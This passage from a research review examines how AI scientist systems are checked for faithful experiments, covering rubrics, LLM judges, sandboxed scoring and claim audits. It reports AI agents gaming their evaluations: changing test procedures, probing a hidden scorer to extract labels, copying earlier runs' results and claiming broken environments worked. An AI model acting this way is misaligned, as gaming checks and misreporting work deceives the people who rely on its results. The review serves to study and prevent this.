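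Some systems now require their own agents to run such comparisons. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that plans a separate ablation for every component of a method it proposes. If any ablation is missing or invalid, the work cannot be marked "fully validated". Each experimental step can also advance only after a validator finds real output files, which protects against agents that report experiments they never ran.

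### The Agentic Scientist

The Agentic Scientist, Sakana AI's October 2026 successor to The AI Scientist-v2, separates planning from execution more strictly than Curie does. In each research cycle, an ideation agent reads the earlier results but may not run anything. It writes a contract with a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a rubric of criteria the experiment must meet. An execution agent then writes the code, runs it through a fixed evaluation program and marks each criterion as passed or failed, noting the evidence.

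Because the rubric comes first, the agent cannot easily lower its standards once it has seen the results. In one project, Ha's team used the system to study a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network. One criterion prohibited the agent from computing the adjustments with a disguised form of backpropagation. Without that criterion, the agent could have reached a high score by using the method the project was meant to replace.

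A program can fail its rubric and still become the starting point for the next cycle. The system treats a contract as complete when an attempt passes every criterion in the rubric, but it builds on a program if the evaluation program accepts it as correct and scores it higher than the previous best.

After the search, other agents run ablations of the winning program. A writing agent drafts the paper and links each claim to the files it is based on. An audit agent, working on a read-only copy, looks for claims that go beyond the data.

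The ablations of The Agentic Scientist itself used a different task, in which the agents improved a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. The original program reached an accuracy of about 52.7% on the validation data, and the best run raised this to about 71.9%. On test data that the agents had never seen, the best programs reached up to 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the original. Ha's team varied three things:

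- **Number of parallel workers.** Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but using four brought no further improvement.
- **Shared memory.** Workers that could read each other's conclusions improved faster, but their final scores were not significantly better than those of isolated workers.
- **Coding agent.** Kimi K3 in an open-source tool called Pi scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, at a quarter of the cost.

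With only three runs per configuration, these comparisons could miss moderate differences. Every configuration uses the rubrics, so the comparisons show how to make the search faster or cheaper, but not whether the checks make its results more reliable.

In the same experiments, the agent changed how the program tested the trained model in two of the three runs with Pi. Neither the rubric checks nor the evaluation program flagged the change. The original program took one answer per problem, whereas altered versions could, for example, take several and count the most common one. This raises the measured accuracy even if the training is no better. The instructions called for a better training method but didn't require the test to stay the same, and no criterion in the initial rubric covered this. Ha's team found the changes only by inspecting the programs by hand, and found similar ones in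 runs without shared memory.

### Faraday and Replica

Curie and The Agentic Scientist put checks around a model without changing the model. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried to train better scientific habits into the model itself. Their agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It plans experiments and hands the coding to GPT-5.5, a far larger OpenAI model, through the coding tool Codex.

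Faraday trained on Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment and reproduce the figure. Many of the original experiments were far too large for these limits, so the agent often has to find a smaller version that still tests the same claim. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), the company's own summary of the project, explains that papers leave out failed attempts, so the agent must rediscover much of what the original researchers learned from them.

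No simple formula can score such an attempt, because a perfect copy of the figure could come from invented data. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, and GPT-5.5 acted as the judge. The judge saw the rubric, the original figure, the code and the full trace, and had ten minutes in which it could also rerun the code. It gave a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions: how closely the figure matched the original, how well the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment was the one the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it had acted honestly. In the later stages of training, the reward was the average over three readings by the judge:

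R = (1/15) · Σ_j Σ_d s_jd

Here s_jd is the score for dimension d in reading j. Faraday attempted each task eight times, and training made the choices in its better attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely. The judge also estimated how much each turn had contributed, so that one good decision in a long attempt would receive more of the credit. When Falck and colleagues removed these estimates late in training, the rewards collapsed after about 50 steps.

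They then compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. According to the judge, Faraday beat both on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks. Faraday had trained on these tasks, so the fairer comparison is the 68 held-out tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It beat both models on 60% of those, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

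Some individual attempts show the habits the training was meant to produce. In one task, a network had to learn to produce a precisely timed rhythm. When training failed at first, the coding tool tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed its network towards the desired rhythm with extra training signals and then picked a version that showed the expected result. Falck and colleagues took such examples from the tasks where the judge rated Faraday furthest ahead, so the examples are not typical.

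### Learning the task or learning the judge

An agent that trains on a judge's scores may learn what that judge likes rather than how to do better science, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Falck and colleagues took precautions such as hiding the rubric from Faraday and giving the judge access to the code. They also asked researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them.

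In the first study, 19 people produced 76 rankings, each of six attempts. Falck and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of attempts in the same order, and chance would give 50%. The "plain judge" in the table is GPT-5.5 given the same general instructions for every task instead of a rubric.

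| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings by the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two readings by the plain judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Plain judge and people | 0.15 | about 58% |

These numbers only weakly support Falck and colleagues' conclusion that the rubric judge reliably captures human taste. Where the two judges disagreed, people sided with the rubric judge on 63% of pairs, not significantly more than half (p = 0.109). The test was hard because it used ten tasks on which the judges disagreed strongly, and even people often disagreed with each other. Agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

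Averaging several of the judge's readings removes random noise from the reward but not a bias that appears in every reading. If the judge consistently rewards something that scientists don't value, training will reinforce it more efficiently than it would with a noisier reward.

The second study is more favourable to Faraday. It used only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both competitors. People also put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, far more than the third expected by chance. So when the judge gives Faraday a large lead, people usually agree that its work is best. But Faraday's average lead is much smaller than 0.2, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show whether people prefer Faraday's work overall.

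Another experiment makes it less likely that Faraday only learned a few tricks for pleasing the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback each time, but the final instructions did not meaningfully improve its results. Most of them are sound scientific advice, such as not adjusting a simplified model until it matches the paper. They also include an explanation of how the work will be scored and a warning that admitting to a shortcut earns no credit. If knowing this were enough to please the judge, GPT-5.5 should have caught up with Faraday.

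The separate scores for the five dimensions are less favourable to Faraday. On the training tasks, it led in the depth of its experiments, support for the paper's claim and the appearance of the figure. It only matched Claude on honesty and on running the experiment the paper described, the two dimensions closest to experimental fidelity.

Rewarding support for a paper's claim is also a problem because some published claims are false. Replica mostly avoids this by using well-known papers, but a further test did not. Claude altered figures from ten papers to create 20 tasks, half of which changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite. For example, a well-known paper from 2006 showed that a neural network can compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers and still keep the digits apart, while a standard linear method mixes them up. In the altered paper, the network does no better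 than the linear method. An honest experiment would probably contradict the altered paper, but the judge's reference was the altered figure.

Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. Falck and colleagues see this as a sign that it can innovate, but warn that they never compared the judge with people on such tasks. The scores do not show whether Faraday reported the contradictions or produced results that matched the altered papers. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that recognise results that don't replicate, and agents that report them honestly. Inherent says it is still investigating how to reduce reward hacking.

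### Checkers that share the agent's errors

A check can fail even when nobody trains against it. Suppose 30 of 100 experiments are flawed and a checker catches 70% of the flaws, which leaves nine. A second checker with the same catch rate would leave about three if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but all nine if it missed the same flaws. A checker built on the agent's own model has a similar weakness, because the misunderstanding that led the agent to write the wrong code may also lead the checker to accept it. The same can happen in automated audits of finished papers and among agents that review one another's work.

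A direct test would give the same experiments to two checkers, one built on the agent's own model and one on a different model, and count the flaws each missed. The evidence from these three projects is less direct. Curie used GPT-4o throughout, and in more than a quarter of its runs the code did not follow the plan, although its setup validator is meant to catch this. Kon and colleagues let a language model grade the other three measures but graded this one by hand, because such mismatches are hard to detect. Curie's validator has to make the same judgement automatically.

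In The Agentic Scientist, the agent that writes the code also decides whether it has met the rubric. Ha's team acknowledge that using the same models for research and review is circular. Their study of training without backpropagation, which came from a development version of the system and was accepted by a conference on artificial life, illustrates some of the errors the system can miss. Before submission, people changed a claim that the new method significantly outperformed the standard one to say that the two performed on par, and removed several citations that did not support the text. The final version of the system may catch more of these errors.

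With Faraday, GPT-5.5 both writes the code and judges the result. A preference for its own work cannot easily explain why Faraday beat GPT-5.5 working alone, since GPT-5.5 wrote the code in both cases. That preference could have helped Faraday against Claude, but the same judge scored Claude above GPT-5.5 working alone, so any such preference is probably not strong. Neither comparison shows how often GPT-5.5 overlooked its own coding mistakes when judging.

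Ha's team suggest drawing reviewers from several families of models. This should help, but among the models Bisht and colleagues tested, even those from different companies proposed similar hypotheses. Using a different model would also have helped little in the Pi runs, because the rubric that failed there had no criterion about changing the test. Ha's team therefore also want to turn criteria into automated tests wherever possible and to have independent experiments reproduce each claim. In the Pi runs, a simpler safeguard would have been enough: collecting and scoring the trained model's answers with a separate program that the agent could not edit.

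## ResearchGym and ResearchEnvBench: controlled places to run experiments

A controlled execution environment consists of the machine, the installed software, the data, the agent's permissions and scoring code that the agent cannot edit. Controlling all of these protects the score and makes it easier to tell why an experiment failed.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could install everything needed to run Meta's code for its Sapiens vision models. Two agents installed a library that looked correctly set up but lacked a compiled component needed for training. Each had spent more than ten minutes and built an environment of over 11 gigabytes, but the program still stopped with an error. If the agents had been using this code to test a new idea, the experiment would have failed however good the idea was.

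Other faults produce no error message. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from real bugs in widely used software such as PyTorch, the library researchers use to write most neural networks. The bugs let training finish but lower the score, so an agent that encounters one could easily conclude that its idea is weak.

Suppose 30 of 100 ideas would work, and the installation is sound in half of the experiments, for good and bad ideas alike. Then 85 experiments fail, and 15 of those tested good ideas that the researcher may throw away.

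Developers can avoid most of this by giving every agent the same environment, already installed and tested. They usually supply it as a container, a package that holds a program and the exact versions of the software it needs. Before any agent starts, they run a positive control, a method known to work. If that method reaches its published score in the container but the agent's method falls short of it, the installation is probably not the cause. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) make the same point about tests of agents in general, where a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software rather than a lack of ability.

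### Five papers with their methods removed

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built containers of this kind from five papers that had won distinctions at machine-learning and language-processing conferences in 2025. They started with 1,387 papers, used GPT-5 to help cut the list to 90, and chose the final five by hand. The papers cover:

- teaching an image classifier new categories without losing the old ones
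- splitting materials-science text into units that a language model can process
- matching images with text when the queries differ from the training data
- explaining a network's predictions about time series
- reusing past experience in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error

ResearchGym removed the new method from each paper's code and kept the datasets, baselines and evaluation scripts. As a positive control, it temporarily restored the method and came close to the published scores. The removal was not always complete. In the image-classifier task, for example, ResearchGym kept some general code that could steer agents towards the same family of methods as the paper's own.

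The agent receives the remaining code, a description of the goal and a table of baseline results with an empty row for its own method. It has to think of a method, code it and test it on one graphics processor. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which mostly apply the method to different datasets or settings. Each task has a primary sub-task that the agent should attempt first. Agents can search the web, but the environment blocks 160 addresses where they might find the original papers.

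The scoring code comes from the papers, so no LLM judge is involved. To compare results across tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of the withheld method. This ratio can make an agent look more successful than it was. In the image-classifier task, the withheld method reached an accuracy of 88.0%, the best baseline 86.8% and GPT-5's best run 80.4%. The ratio for that run is about 0.91, but the agent would have done better by running the baseline it had been given.

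### One success in fifteen runs

GPT-5 attempted each task three times in a simple scaffold, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A sub-task counted as completed as long as GPT-5 produced a valid result. One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%.

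Even the successful run, on time series, beat the baseline on only one of the task's two metrics. GPT-5 scored 0.589 on the first, well above the baseline (0.448) and the withheld method (0.463). On the second it scored 0.525, below the baseline (0.573) and the withheld method (0.602). The 11.5% improvement that Garikaparthi and colleagues report is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss.

Because the software was already installed, ResearchGym could test whether the agent lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. It repeated each task with a short description of the withheld method. In the image-classifier task, the agent followed the description faithfully and reached 78.5%, slightly less than its best run without help. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood that it should train a network to generate artificial experience, but the network never produced any, and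 the final score was under 2% of the withheld method's.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is the bigger obstacle, but their evidence is mixed. On the materials-science text task, the run with the hint reached 0.83 of the withheld method's score, compared with 0.49 for the best run without it. The average share of completed sub-tasks also rose to 56.2%. There was only one hinted run per task, so either difference could be luck, but the results do not rule out that better ideas would help.

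A fixed environment doesn't prevent every technical failure either. In the hinted reinforcement-learning run, functions were missing from a simulation library, although the developers had taken particular care with the software for that task. In another run, the training crashed, but the agent kept waiting for more output. It noticed that the training log had stopped changing at 12:57, checked the log at least six times that evening, and each time assumed the output was only delayed.

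Two newer agents had one run per task, with a budget of $20 and 24 hours. Codex with GPT-5.2 completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%. Neither appears to have beaten a baseline on any primary sub-task. Claude Code came closest, reaching 0.985 of the withheld method's score on the image-classifier task, where the baseline reaches about 0.99. Both agents were better than GPT-5 at finishing experiments, perhaps partly because of the larger budget, but they were no better at inventing methods.

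OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models, but higher scores from those would be harder to interpret. The five papers became public after GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024. More recent training data may include the withheld methods, and a model trained on that data could use them even with websites blocked.

The AI Scientist-v2 did worst, with no score on most tasks. This was partly because its built-in instructions are to generate synthetic data, whereas these tasks require the data supplied. The substituted datasets that Luo and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the scaffold as well as the model.

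### Checking for tampering after the run

ResearchGym's scoring code is in the agent's workspace. The agent can run it at any time, and the instructions encourage it to learn from the results. The agent could therefore edit the code, or leave it unchanged but try many methods and keep the one with the best test score.

A second agent, based on GPT-5, inspects each finished run for tampering. It compares the scoring files with the originals, looks for results typed in by hand, and checks that every reported number comes from a computation that actually ran. It marked 11 of 42 runs as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in all 11. These confirmations are weak evidence of how much cheating the inspector missed. Li and colleagues set models the harder task of locating the exact commands an agent had used to game its score. They used 169 long traces. In 41, the agent had gamed the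 score on its own, and the other 128 were real runs into which a language model had inserted the offending commands. A typical trace had hundreds of commands, only one of which was offending, and the best model scored 64.9 out of 100.

Two incidents with Claude Code show what isolation can and cannot prevent. In the first, the agent couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the computer, found folders from earlier runs and copied their results. This happened during early development, and the developers prevented it in all final runs by isolating the workspaces.

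In the second, the agent reported 79.0% accuracy at finding text for an image and 79.3% at finding images for a text. Both numbers were real, but they came from different versions of the method, and each version scored 0.1% in the other direction. The reviewers threw out the result. The agent had not touched the scoring code or any forbidden file, so the problem could be found only by checking which version produced each number.

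### Installing the software from scratch

ResearchGym doesn't test installation, but an agent that works with unfamiliar code has to do it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested installation alone. They chose 44 code repositories from AI research, all created since January 2024. Each agent started in a container with two graphics processors and their drivers, but without PyTorch or similar software. It could add files but not change the repository's code, so it couldn't get a program to run by removing the difficult parts.

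After the agent finished, hidden tests checked the environment at six levels, C0 to C5. C0 is the share of software imports still missing, so lower is better. C1 to C4 are success rates, and C5 counts false statements in the agent's report. Codex ran on GPT-5.1-Codex, and NexAU, another scaffold, ran on DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1.

| Level | What the test checks | Codex | Claude Code with GLM-4.7 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | NexAU |
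|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Imports still missing | 23.6% | 26.6% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| C1 | Program runs on an ordinary processor | 58.6% | 55.2% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| C2 | Software can use the graphics processor | 79.5% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| C3 | Program runs on one graphics processor | 44.2% | 48.8% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| C4 | Program runs on several graphics processors | 34.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
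| C5 | False statements about the environment | 4 | 18 | 20 | 16 |

The rates exclude repositories to which a test doesn't apply, so C1 covers 29 repositories and C4 covers 32. C2 has the highest rates because it doesn't involve the repository's program. An agent that stopped at C2 would count about nine in ten cases as successes, but the program ran on a graphics processor in fewer than half.

Codex had the fewest missing imports and also the lowest rate at C2, so counting imports is a poor substitute for running the code. Many failures involved components that must be compiled for a specific combination of software and hardware, as with Sapiens, while others came from small tools that a person would have installed quickly.

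C5 covers whether the agent reports all this honestly. Of the 58 false statements, 55 were claims that something worked when it did not. In one repository, the agent reported that the model was ready to run, but the first test failed because a component was missing. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to infer success from a clean installation log without running the program. Codex made far fewer false claims because it often left uncertain entries blank. This did not make its environments any better, but the next person can see that a blank entry needs checking. If the entry is a false "ok", they may look for a fault in the idea instead of the environment.

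Even the top levels show only that a program starts and computes something in a small test, not that it reproduces the paper's results. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably install software more reliably. Requiring an agent to run a short version of the real experiment before it reports success would still be an easy precaution.

### Equal tools and known costs

Even in identical containers, one agent can have an advantage over another because it has a better search engine or a larger budget. *AstaBench*, a suite of more than 2,400 research problems presented at ICLR 2026, aims to separate these advantages from skill. It gives agents the same search tools, so that a difference in literature review, for example, does not simply reflect access to a better database, and it accounts for the cost of running each agent.

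Cost matters because an agent can raise its score by making repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the agent can recognise a success, five independent attempts give it a 67% chance. In a table that lists only success rates, it would look more than three times as capable. But using more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) doesn't always help. In ResearchEnvBench, NexAU used about 20 times as many as Codex and had the same success rate at C4.

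The ResearchGym results have this weakness, since the newer agents had twice the money and time of GPT-5's standard runs. AstaBench standardises its tools, but Garikaparthi and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that rely on LLM judges, so its grades depend partly on another model's output. AstaBench evaluated 57 agents and found progress on some individual skills, but concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance as a whole.

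### A protected score that agents still gamed

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, kept both the scoring code and the correct answers out of the agents' reach. Their research problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a small language model labelled which of two chat replies was better, with many mistakes, and a larger model had to learn from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

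PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is at 60%, the student at 75% and the ceiling at 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The gain is large, although the comparison was uneven because the agents could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

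The agents worked in separate sandboxes that contained no correct labels. They sent their predictions to a remote program, which returned only the PGR, and they could do this as often as they liked. That was enough for them to game the score in several ways:

- **Extracting answers.** An agent submitted its predictions twice with a single answer changed. The higher score revealed the correct label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
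- **Choosing lucky seeds.** In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
- **Bypassing the teacher.** In mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.

The first trick has a small effect by itself, since five corrected answers on a test set of 1,000 examples add at most half a percentage point of accuracy. But each submission can reveal another label, and Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

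*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The 0.97 is still the best of many results on a test set that the agents consulted throughout, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this set served in effect as a validation set. They therefore tried the two best methods on new tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Another method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, produced no detectable improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system.

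So the agents found something real, but the original score overstated how widely it would apply. Testing on harder examples of the same kind would not have shown this. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited quirks of the data also did well on the separate, harder test sets, because those sets had the same quirks.

Wen and colleagues also report that agents did worse in development runs when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. This seems to be only limited evidence against systems such as Curie, which check each stage, because the measure of success was again the PGR. A workflow that made results more trustworthy without raising the PGR would have looked like a failure.

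*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, closed several of these gaps. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to behave better in ten respects, such as deceiving users less. The agents submitted the trained models themselves, and a separate program tested the models on examples the agents never saw. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change later, and a monitor compared this description with the code.

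The score combined three to five benchmarks by their geometric mean, which is zero if any of them fails to improve. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60% but score zero here. The agents didn't know that another, hidden benchmark existed. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect behaviour, depending on the problem, and that the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

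In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents choose training data for language models in a sandbox that never contains the final benchmarks. When Claude Opus 5 chose the data, scores on some of these hidden benchmarks rose and others fell. A fixed score would reveal the losses only if it covered all the abilities those benchmarks test. Many research questions have no agreed score, so people who know the subject must judge the results.

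## ScientistOne and ABE-Ralph: tracing claims and checking the experiments behind them

People can judge a result only if they can find out how the agent arrived at it. In May 2026, researchers at Google Cloud proposed a rule to make this possible. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) requires every claim in a paper to trace back, through recorded steps called an evidence chain, to a source such as a log entry, a piece of code or a published paper. The researchers also built an AI scientist system, ScientistOne, that follows the rule as it writes, and an audit that checks finished papers from any system.

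### Four types of claim

In Cloudcast, one of the problems they used, the goal is to find the cheapest routes for copying data between cloud data centres. Suppose a paper about Cloudcast contains the four sentences below. The sentences are invented, but the costs come from published results.

| Type of claim | Sample sentence | Where its chain leads |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "The EvoX system reached a cost of 623.69." | To a database entry for the EvoX paper, then to the result in that paper |
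| Numerical | "Our program reached a cost of 618.08." | To the line of the log where the scoring program recorded 618.08 |
| Methodological | "Our program first lets data split across many routes, then uses the busiest ones to choose whole routes." | To the functions in the code that carry out these two steps |
| Conclusion | "Our routes cost 1.3% less than the human expert's." | To the logged 618.08 and the expert's published 626.24, then to the calculation (626.24 − 618.08) / 626.24 |

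If either cost is wrong, the conclusion is wrong too. Many conclusions are harder to trace, because no calculation turns a set of scores into a phrase such as "near-optimal". Meng and colleagues leave theoretical properties and qualitative observations out of their four types, since checking them takes expert judgement.

### Tagging claims before writing the text

ScientistOne reads up to 100 papers on its topic, tries solutions in parallel and runs ablations on the best one. A language model then writes an outline and tags every factual claim with its source. The tag for the numerical claim above would give the name of the experiment log and the line number where 618.08 appears. Other tags point to a citation, a score file or an ablation.

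Ordinary code then checks that each tagged item exists and that the headline score matches the best run. A language model looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair baselines, and the system rewrites the outline to fix them. If too few claims have support after two rounds, the system abandons the paper. Otherwise it writes the text one section at a time. The system's Claim Verifier then checks each tagged sentence against its source again, because rephrasing can change a claim's meaning.

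The verifier's rules are looser than the standard they are meant to enforce. To check a citation, a language model reads only the abstract of the cited paper. To check a method, the verifier looks for similar wording in the experiment log and does not read the code. It has no rule for checking conclusions, which Meng and colleagues list as an open problem.

The verifier accepts any number within 5% of the logged value. In the Cloudcast example, a paper could therefore report a cost of 590 instead of 618.08, which would raise the reported saving over the human expert from 1.3% to 5.8%. The separate check on the headline score should catch that error, but the other numbers in a paper get only the 5% check. Of 639 numbers in ScientistOne's 15 main test papers, 627 passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU". The high pass rate is not surprising, because the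 system had already used the same verifier to correct its drafts.

ScientistOne removes all the tags before it finishes, so readers need the stored records as well as the paper to follow the chains. Agents can keep such records on a large scale. One society of 936 agents kept a ledger of 1.92 million numbers. Well-organised records also seem to help auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered 25 claims to inflate the results and asked an audit agent to find them. The auditor did better with records from DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, than with files from two other agents.

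### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues tested ScientistOne against The AI Scientist-v2 and three other AI scientist systems: AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems research, which makes 15 papers per system and 75 in all. Every system used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit consists of four checks:

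- **Score verification.** The auditors run the submitted program through the official scoring program five times and compare the result with the score in the paper. The two may differ by 1%, or by three standard deviations of the repeated scores if that is more.
- **Rule violations.** Five LLM judges look for code that exploits the scoring program or breaks the rules of the task, and the majority decides.
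- **References.** Software looks up every reference in four scholarly databases. A reference that matches no record counts as invented.
- **Agreement of method and code.** LLM judges read the paper's method section beside the program. They ignore simplifications and object only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

| System | Scores verified | Papers with rule violations | Invented references | Method agrees with code |
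|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The four older systems invented up to 21% of their references, as few as 42% of their scores were verified, and agreement between their methods and code ranged from 20% to 80%.

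The totals differ because the checks count different things. Rule violations and method agreement cover all 15 papers per system. Score verification covers only 12, because one of the five problems includes running time in its score, and running time depends on the computer. The reference check counts entries in bibliographies, which vary in length. ScientistOne's papers list 55 references on average, which would make about 830 entries, but Meng and colleagues report 337 without explaining the difference. If they checked only some of the entries, the zero applies only to those.

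Small totals also limit what we can conclude from the table. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and DeepScientist missed only one. The difference between 14 and 12 papers whose method agrees with the code could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.6, Fisher's exact test).

The causes of the failures are more useful to a developer than the totals. DeepScientist had instructions and tools for looking up references in scholarly databases, but it never used the tools in any of its 15 runs and wrote every reference from memory. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist-v2 both take references from database results, and neither invented any. A compulsory lookup therefore seems to be enough to prevent invented references, even in a system that has no evidence chains for its other claims. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references are all the same real paper,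 cited under a wrong title that came from a list of classic papers its developers had compiled by hand.

Failed score checks also had several causes. In four of The AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had access to every version's score and reported one from a version other than the final program. In one case the selected program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. This resembles the post-hoc selection that Luo and colleagues found in the same system. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them. Their scores couldn't be reproduced, but that doesn't show that the reported scores were false.

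ScientistOne's one mismatch between method and code was serious. A paper on Cloudcast described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. The Claim Verifier did not flag the description, perhaps because it compares methods with the log, and the log records how a language model developed the program.

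### The auditors' own system

Meng and colleagues wrote the standard, built a system to meet it and then ran the audit. This doesn't invalidate the results, because the team applied the same checks to every system, human reviewers confirmed the failures on the first three checks, and anyone with the files can rerun a program or look up a reference. But ScientistOne had an advantage, because the other developers didn't have this standard to build to. ScientistOne takes its references from Semantic Scholar, one of the databases the auditors use to check them, and it discards programs with suspected rule violations before writing about them.

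The audit can miss rule violations. In LLM-SQL, one of the five problems, the task is to order a table's columns so that a language model can reuse as much stored text as possible. AI-Researcher's program instead moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but scrambled the table. The scoring program did not detect this because it counts rows and characters but doesn't check which column each value is in. The judges counted this as a violation. One DeepScientist program and one ScientistOne program use the same trick, but only two of the five judges flagged the first and only one flagged the second. Meng and colleagues disclose this and still report zero violations for both systems. If they had counted every case they found, each of the three systems would have one violation.

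The comparison is also unfair to The AI Scientist-v2. Its developers designed it for training neural networks, so Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions. They also added the official scoring program to its starting code. The agent copied that code to tune its programs, and this copying counted as a rule violation in all ten flagged papers. Meng and colleagues also replaced the program the system had selected with its highest-scoring one but did not have the paper rewritten, so the paper described a different algorithm from the program's in all 15 runs. They advise readers to disregard this system's results for rule violations and method agreement. They consider its score verification valid, although the same replacement could have affected that too.

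Other evidence suggests that rankings from such audits may be more reliable than the exact rates. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports an audit of papers by nine research agents in which a second LLM judge passed twice as many submissions as the official judge. But when the agents were grouped by company, both judges ranked the groups in the same order.

An independent audit of ScientistOne would settle more questions than further tests by its developers. Meng and colleagues have published 21 of its papers with the code, so outsiders can check those. Outsiders cannot easily produce new ones, because Google had not announced an open version as of June 2026, according to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *ScientistOne*. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes the system as an experimental research prototype.

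### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

One AutoResearchClaw paper in the audit reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a problem whose scores run from 0 to 1. The number came from the agent's program, which had computed an internal measure of how much text a model could reuse, and the paper presented it as the official score. The paper also defined the measure, compared it with a baseline and drew reasonable conclusions. The auditors caught the mistake because the problem has an official scoring program, and the submitted code crashed on it.

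Most research has no official scoring program. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a successful check certifies only the file or program it examined, and no procedure can decide in general whether that file or program matches the author's claim. Matching the two is a problem of experimental fidelity.

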